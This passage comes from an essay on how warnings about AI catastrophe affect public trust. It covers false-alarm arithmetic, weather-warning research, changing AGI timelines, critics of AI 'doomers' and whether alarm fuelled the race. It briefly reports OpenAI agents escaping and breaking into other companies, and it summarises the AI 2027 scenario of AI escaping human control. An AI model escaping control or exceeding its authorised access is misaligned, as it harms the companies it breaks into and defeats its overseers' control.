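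How important people say an issue is also depends on how the question is worded. AI ranked low in Seismic's 2025 survey but higher a year later in the 15-country survey, which asked about the next five years. People are more likely to name AI when given a list of concerns than when given a choice of two issues. They are also more likely to name it when asked to look five years ahead, because the technology is still developing.

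Jain's poll took place before the summer's events, so more than 6 percent of voters may now put AI among their top two issues. But a campaign can't assume that voters who become more afraid of AI will give it higher priority, since the voters in that poll who already expected the worst were barely more likely than others to put AI first.

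## What a mistaken or self-defeating alarm costs

Campaigners may be tempted to sound more alarmed or name a nearer date when listeners agree that AI could kill everyone but then vote on the cost of living. This risks a false alarm, a warning of an event that does not happen or does not happen when predicted. The opposite mistake is to warn so mildly or so late that nobody acts. Much of the disagreement about tone is about which mistake is worse.

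Katja Grace, who led the online reading group on Bostrom's book, thinks people are too afraid of raising false alarms. On the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, she points out that if losing the flock to wolves is a hundred times worse than a needless warning, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. But this reasoning depends on the warning working and the neighbors still coming after false alarms, and neither is certain with AI.

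### Counting the next warning

Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm and has a 10 percent chance of happening, and a strong warning has a 5 percent chance of preventing it. If the disaster was never coming, the warning does 2 units of harm, for example by delaying useful medicines. A few years later, the same people need to warn about another danger, as harmful as the first. It has a 20 percent chance of happening, and they would have a 10 percent chance of preventing it if the public still trusted them. The later warning would then be worth 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20 units. A false alarm now would reduce that by a tenth, or 2 units.

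The strong warning saves 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5 units on average. It also has a 90 percent chance of being a false alarm, which costs 2 units directly and 2 in lost trust, or 3.6 on average. It is worth giving, but only by 1.4 units, and changing a single number can reverse the answer:

| Change to the example | Expected gain from the strong warning |
|---|---|
| None | +1.4 |
| The disaster has a 5% chance of happening | −1.3 |
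| The disaster has a 50% chance of happening | +23 |
| The warning has a 2% chance of preventing it | −1.6 |
| A false alarm wastes 10 units | −5.8 |
| A false alarm costs a quarter of the later warning's value | −1.3 |
| There will be no later warning | +3.2 |

The same method can compare a strong warning with a mild one, if each number is the difference between the two.

Someone who expects superintelligence next year has much less reason to preserve credibility for 2035 than someone who expects it in 2050. People who fear, as Bostrom does, that alarm could lead to a permanent ban will put the harm from a false alarm much higher than 2 units.

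Even a warning about extinction can be a mistake, because a false alarm reduces trust in a later warning that may also be about extinction. If the disaster does a million units of harm instead of 1,000, the harm from lost trust grows in the same proportion. The strong warning is then still a mistake if a false alarm would reduce the later warning's value by more than about 28 percent.

Speakers and listeners may also disagree about the stakes. A commenter on *How much should the ideal person cry wolf?* imagined a shepherd for whom a wolf attack would be a hundred times worse than giving a warning, and neighbors for whom it would be only ten times worse than responding. The shepherd's twentieth false alarm may be worthwhile for him but not for them, and then nobody responds to the twenty-first. A campaigner who counts future generations is in a similar position when warning voters who mostly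 care about people alive now.

False alarms are hard to avoid because warnings have to come early, when the evidence is weaker. Governments need years to negotiate a treaty, so a warning a month before the disaster is almost useless. A warning that works can also look like a false alarm afterwards. Programmers spent years fixing the millennium bug, and when little went wrong in January 2000, many people concluded that there had never been a problem.

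### False alarms about ice and floods

Weather forecasters have studied how false alarms affect trust. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked 354 participants to decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads ahead of a possible freeze. Some participants had a decision aid that recommended salting whenever the probability of freezing passed a threshold.

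When the researchers added nine false alarms, so that 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were mistaken, participants became less likely to follow the advice. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the effect was moderate, and people responded best when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar experiment, in which participants chose between carrying on as normal and taking a costly precaution. Recommendations alone were better at getting people to carry on as normal, but probabilities were better at getting them to take the precaution. An unqualified "act now" conveys false certainty, so people lose trust in it when nothing happens. Forecasts that gave both a probability and a recommendation had most of the advantages of each. Explaining how the forecaster had turned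 risks into recommendations did not seem to be an adequate substitute for giving the probabilities.

The effect can be larger outside the laboratory. In Carnation, a Washington State town below a dam, evacuation sirens repeatedly went off by mistake. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up".

These findings suggest that "at least one chance in ten, so we should do this" would lose less credibility than "we are all going to die" if a decade passed without catastrophe. But participants in the experiments could learn how far to trust a forecast by making many decisions and seeing how each turned out, which nobody can do with extinction.

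A year without disaster is also weak evidence against a forecast that disaster was possible but unlikely. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people living normally, because they would be dead, enslaved or caught up in the consequences. If a reader initially considers his estimate and a skeptic's 1 percent equally likely to be right, a year in which nothing happens lowers the probability that his was right only from 50 percent to about 45 percent, since 0.8/(0.8 + 0.99) ≈ 0.45. Many people would nevertheless conclude that he had raised a false alarm.

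In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) complains that Shlegeris buried the danger under "dry qualifiers", and that Evan Hubinger gave his own figure of more than 10 percent as if it were "a fun little factoid". The weather research supports giving a probability, as both men did, but the most useful forecasts in that research also included advice on what to do, which Hubinger's much-quoted sentence lacks.

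### The moving dates of *AI 2027*

The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027*, the scenario from which Pinker quoted the killer drones. In it, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might take over its own development during 2027 and then escape human control. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year (their mode), not the date by which the chance would reach 50 percent (their median). You can give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think a later date is more likely than not.

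The authors said so when they published it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compared the story to an "80th percentile fast scenario" and explained that they had kept 2027 partly because it would be "annoying to change". Two of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, later listed their past medians for AGI, by which they mean AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks:

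| When they gave it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The press treated the latest changes as a retreat. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that journalists had compared the project's old mode with its new medians, and had presented a result based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view.

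Even after the correction, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported in October that Kokotajlo had moved his median by seven years, from 2027, when it had moved by about two and a half. By then he had also shortened his timelines again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought his date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The headlines also didn't mention that Lifland's median had come forward by 29 years before it went back by four.

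*AI 2027* is partly to blame. It has a year in its title, and its opening had no note about the authors' median forecasts until November 2025.

Lifland and Kokotajlo have checked their predictions more carefully than most forecasters. In February 2026, their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the speed they had predicted, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. It also acknowledged that China had apparently not merged its AI projects, although in the scenario it does so by mid-2026. The biggest error was the prediction that the public would come to see AI as a more important issue, since the survey they had chosen showed no increase.

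Then on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) returned to forecasting a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI. But it said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at 1.3 the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

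Forecasters who respond to evidence should sometimes move their dates earlier and sometimes later. But someone who only reads headlines sees a forecast that moved from 2027 to 2034 and back to 2027 within twenty months. The new forecast also assumes no slowdown, so if companies follow the forecasters' advice and pause, the forecasters will seem to have been wrong.

### Have safety advocates cried wolf?

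*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, lists years of alarms about lost jobs, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and concludes that "None of that has come to pass." But some loss of control had occurred, since OpenAI's agents had escaped and broken into other companies less than three months before the article appeared. Jones also includes Bill Gates's promise to get rid of spam and Elon Musk's promise to put a man on Mars, which were optimistic predictions, not warnings.

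In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) recalls that after the First World War a British prime minister said the next one would wipe out European civilization, and that in 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau saw the world heading inevitably for nuclear war. This record is a reason to distrust eloquent people who are certain of doom. It is a weaker reason to distrust someone who puts the risk at 10 percent. Some of the earlier warnings may also have helped prevent the disasters they described.

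In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the opposite complaint, that the argument for doom makes no testable predictions. Both criticisms can be fair to the movement as a whole, but they can't both apply to the same claim, because an untestable prediction can't have failed.

The open letters since 2023 gave no date for a catastrophe, and most of the dates given in other prominent warnings haven't passed yet. Max Tegmark said in 2025 that we were two years from "something we could lose control over", according to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). Jacob Coxon warned about the end of the decade, and Hubinger about the next ten years. One of Yudkowsky's early predictions was wrong.

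The 2023 pause letter is the critics' best example. The labs ignored it, and models far stronger than GPT-4 have not yet caused a catastrophe. The signers never said disaster would come within months, but they may, as Amodei believes, have asked for a pause too early for it to do much good.

On the speed of AI progress, the people who sounded alarmist were much closer to right than their critics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it scored 94 percent by September. In late 2024 over a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published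 an AI's solution to one in September 2026. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be earning only $38 billion a year by that month, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

In early 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was still sure that the forecasts had been far too aggressive. His *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* quotes his essay from the previous summer, which said timelines of two to three years didn't "pass the sniff test", and approvingly cites another critic who called the doomers' predictions wrong "nearly without exception". That judgment now looks wrong, at least about what AI can do. But people who correctly predicted fast progress could still be wrong about extinction, and Todd notes that large effects on employment and economic growth haven't appeared.

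### Whether the warnings started the race

A warning can also do harm when people believe it. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that people who said superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful inspired others to try to build it. He says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of Yudkowsky's movement whether their campaign might do this, and that both thought it entirely plausible and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

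Some of the history supports him. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel at a cocktail party, and Thiel gave them $2.25 million, according to Arc. Sam Altman later joked that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else.

OpenAI's origins are better documented. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* points out that Altman and Musk had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and met him in 2015. In May of that year, Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. In the longer version of the email, in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI".

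Musk reasoned the same way in 2023, when he founded another AI company, xAI. He said AGI seemed to be coming, so the choice was to "either be a spectator or a participant" (Fortune (2023)). He still feared it in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune (2026)).

Fear was only part of the reason for these decisions. Altman also believed that nobody could stop AI, and without that belief his fear would have been a reason to oppose Google's project rather than start another. Bostrom's image of the children with a bomb may have encouraged this reasoning, since he says some "little idiot" is almost certain to press the button. He recommended working on safety, but a confident reader could decide that it would be better to build the AI himself. If so, the belief that nobody could stop AI did at least as much harm as the alarm about it.

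The main reply is that the race would have happened anyway. DeepMind's founders already wanted to build AGI, and Google later paid at least $400 million for the company, so another investor might well have backed them. Altman was responding to an existing competitor. Companies also make money from AI whether or not anyone fears it, and Marcus himself says America and China would both have had large language models "no matter what".

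These points make it unlikely that the warnings determined whether anyone would build advanced AI, though the warnings could still have affected when. Early money and talented founders are hard to replace, and OpenAI may have brought today's systems forward by a year or more. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so anyone who agrees should consider losing that time a serious loss. But the same warnings created much of the field of AI safety, and nobody can say how much smaller it would be without them.

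### Urgency as a reason to race China

Landau-Taylor expected the same mistake with governments. He predicted that officials convinced of AI's importance would develop it for the military rather than regulate it to a halt. Marcus thinks this has begun. When Amodei refused to let the government use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous drones, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to OpenAI. Marcus suspects that the doomers' talk of world-changing AI had made Hegseth more eager to have it. But generals would want useful weapons even without such talk, and Marcus says only that the hype was "perhaps" part of the reason.

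Companies also use the rivalry with China to justify speed. OpenAI said it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI" in the same passage where it promised that AGI would benefit all of humanity. The more powerful listeners think superintelligence will be, the more they fear letting a rival have it first.

Lifland and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself. The American lead would then be short, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A campaigner who talks about China without explaining how theft would shorten the lead will probably make some listeners want to go faster.

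Government interest could also help. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* estimated that the world spends $0.1 billion a year on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable. On those figures, adding $10 billion to each would multiply safety spending about a hundredfold and raise capabilities spending by 5 percent. This only helps if safety researchers can use the money well and get results before the extra capabilities arrive.

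### Living with short timelines

Some people who accept the warnings become fatalistic. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* reports that Nate Soares doesn't save for retirement, and quotes him as saying "We've run out of time" for adequate safeguards. His pessimism hasn't stopped him from campaigning. Others are less resilient, such as the anxious readers who wrote to the journalist Kat Tenbarge after Coxon's resignation.

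The evidence of despair and burnout is mostly anecdotal. Polls measure concern about AI but not effects such as poor sleep. In The Argument's poll, most voters who called extinction likely didn't put AI among their top two issues, so the belief evidently doesn't disrupt most people's lives. The distress is probably concentrated among those who follow the forecasts closely or have built their careers around them.

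Changing dates are a practical problem for these people. Someone who gave up holidays and friendships in 2022 to prepare for AGI in 2027 would have heard in January 2026 that there were probably almost five more years, and in November that there might be only one. Few people can keep up that effort for so long. Even if each year brought a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, there would be a one-in-three chance of five years without one, and they would still need their savings, health and friends during those years.

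Prominent people in the community generally advise against reorganizing one's life around a date. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both urged readers to keep their composure. In a 2023 post, Zvi Mowshowitz advised worried readers to keep making plans that would work in an ordinary future, and to have children if they wanted them.

Belief in short timelines can also lead a community to neglect slow projects. A participant in the LessWrong discussion had talked to more than five funders about research on enhancing human intelligence, and all of them had dismissed it because "timelines short". The participant added that many people who believe in short timelines picked up the belief from others and can't explain the reasons for it. Those funders will have lost nothing by refusing if AGI arrives in 2027, but if it takes until 2045, they will have passed up almost twenty years of work that might have helped.
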